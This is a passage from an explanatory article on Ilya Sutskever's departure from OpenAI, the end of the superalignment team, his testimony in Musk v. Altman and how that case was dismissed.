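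OpenAI also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. In 2023 a hotline might have helped someone like Murati, who had no vote, but Sutskever already had the directors' attention. He lacked a way for them to check his claims without Altman finding out.

### Departure and the end of the superalignment team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI "after almost a decade". Metz reported that Altman called him "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and "a dear friend". Pachocki, who had already succeeded Sutskever as director of research, now replaced him as chief scientist.

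Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team about ten months into the four years that he and Sutskever had given it to solve the problem. The departures alone don't explain the closure, because OpenAI could have appointed new leaders. The company had already refused many of the team's requests for computing power, which suggests that the team had been losing support for some time.

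In his farewell post, which Fortune reproduced, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under the leadership of Altman, Brockman and Murati. About six months earlier, he had sent the board memos against Altman and Brockman, using evidence that came mostly from Murati.

He gave a different emphasis under oath. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had left, Sutskever answered that "ultimately" he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. CTech used the phrase in its headline for *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. The company was Safe Superintelligence, which he had announced in June 2024. Sutskever told Molo its purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research". Asked to explain, he said only that he had a new idea and wanted to try it.

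The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Sutskever could have trusted OpenAI to succeed and still preferred his own idea. But if he was as confident as he wrote, it is a little odd that he immediately founded a company with "safe" in its name to pursue the same goal by other means. At the trial in May 2026, he also testified that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to creating safe AGI, Reuters reported. He was talking about the conduct that led to the firing, so he could have believed that Altman had since improved, but he has offered no account of such a change.

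The farewell post is probably the least reliable of these statements. He wrote it for an audience that included Altman. He also owned a great deal of OpenAI stock, and criticizing the company could have put that stock at risk if he had signed one of its exit agreements. It is not publicly known whether he signed one.

Sutskever's explanation for leaving should also be treated with caution. His word "ultimately" allows for other reasons, and Molo did not ask about them. By May 2024 Sutskever had no board seat and no visible job, and his former subordinate had an equal say over research. A new vision would have been attractive to anyone in that position. He and Altman also had little contact afterwards, despite the friendship Altman described. In October 2025 Sutskever testified that he had last spoken to Altman ten months to a year earlier, and to Brockman about fifteen months earlier.

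In May 2026 CTech reported that Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $3 billion and was last valued at $32 billion. By late August the total raised had reached $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which also reported that the company might soon reveal its first product. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company had made a deal for Nvidia hardware, which gives Sutskever a supply of chips that doesn't depend on Altman.

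### How he judges the firing now

Sutskever's main criticism of the firing is that the process was rushed, which he blames on the board's inexperience. WilmerHale's finding about the timeframe is similar, but it is not independent of his account because he was one of the firm's witnesses.

Inexperience is only part of the explanation, because a more experienced board would also have had to hurry to keep Altman from finding out. But such a board might have made sure beforehand that Murati would defend the decision.

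Sutskever has been much less willing to criticize the decision to fire Altman. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him whether the process had been correct, and he answered only that question. In the published testimony, he does not say that the board should have kept Altman.

Sutskever's comparison with politicians suggests that he has also lowered his expectations of whoever ends up in charge of AGI, though he added that getting someone saintly into the job was "worth trying". He now runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, so his remark about people who are good at handling power could one day apply to him, but Eddy did not ask whether he had considered this.

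At the trial Sutskever told the jury, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," ABC7 News reported. On the day of the firing he had defended the board by appealing to the nonprofit's mission, but by Monday he was helping to dismantle that board to save the company. His remark at the trial would justify both actions, since it implies that the board was only a means to the mission.

The remark also helped OpenAI. Musk's case was that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by changing its structure, and Sutskever was saying that the mission could be separated from the structure. He also testified that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt emphasized this outside court, because without a promise there might be no charitable trust to breach. Sutskever's testimony therefore hurt Altman's reputation but helped OpenAI on a central legal question.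 His shares gave him a reason to want OpenAI to win, though his answer may well have been true.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

The trial ended a week after Sutskever testified. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he wanted the defendants to hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. If Musk had won, the judge could have ordered Altman's removal, which Sutskever had tried and failed to achieve in 2023.

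The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision and dismissed the case.

Musk filed his claim after the legal deadline, so the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether Altman had lied to his executives. Musk sued in 2024, soon after Altman's firing, so the events he waited too long to sue over presumably happened before it.

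A verdict on the merits would not have settled whether Altman misled Murati and Sutskever either, because he could have misled them without breaking any of OpenAI's promises to Musk, or the reverse. The lawyers disagreed about how relevant the firing was to the case. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, repeatedly objected that Eddy's questions about it were a waste of time, and Eddy replied that a magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC7 News reported.
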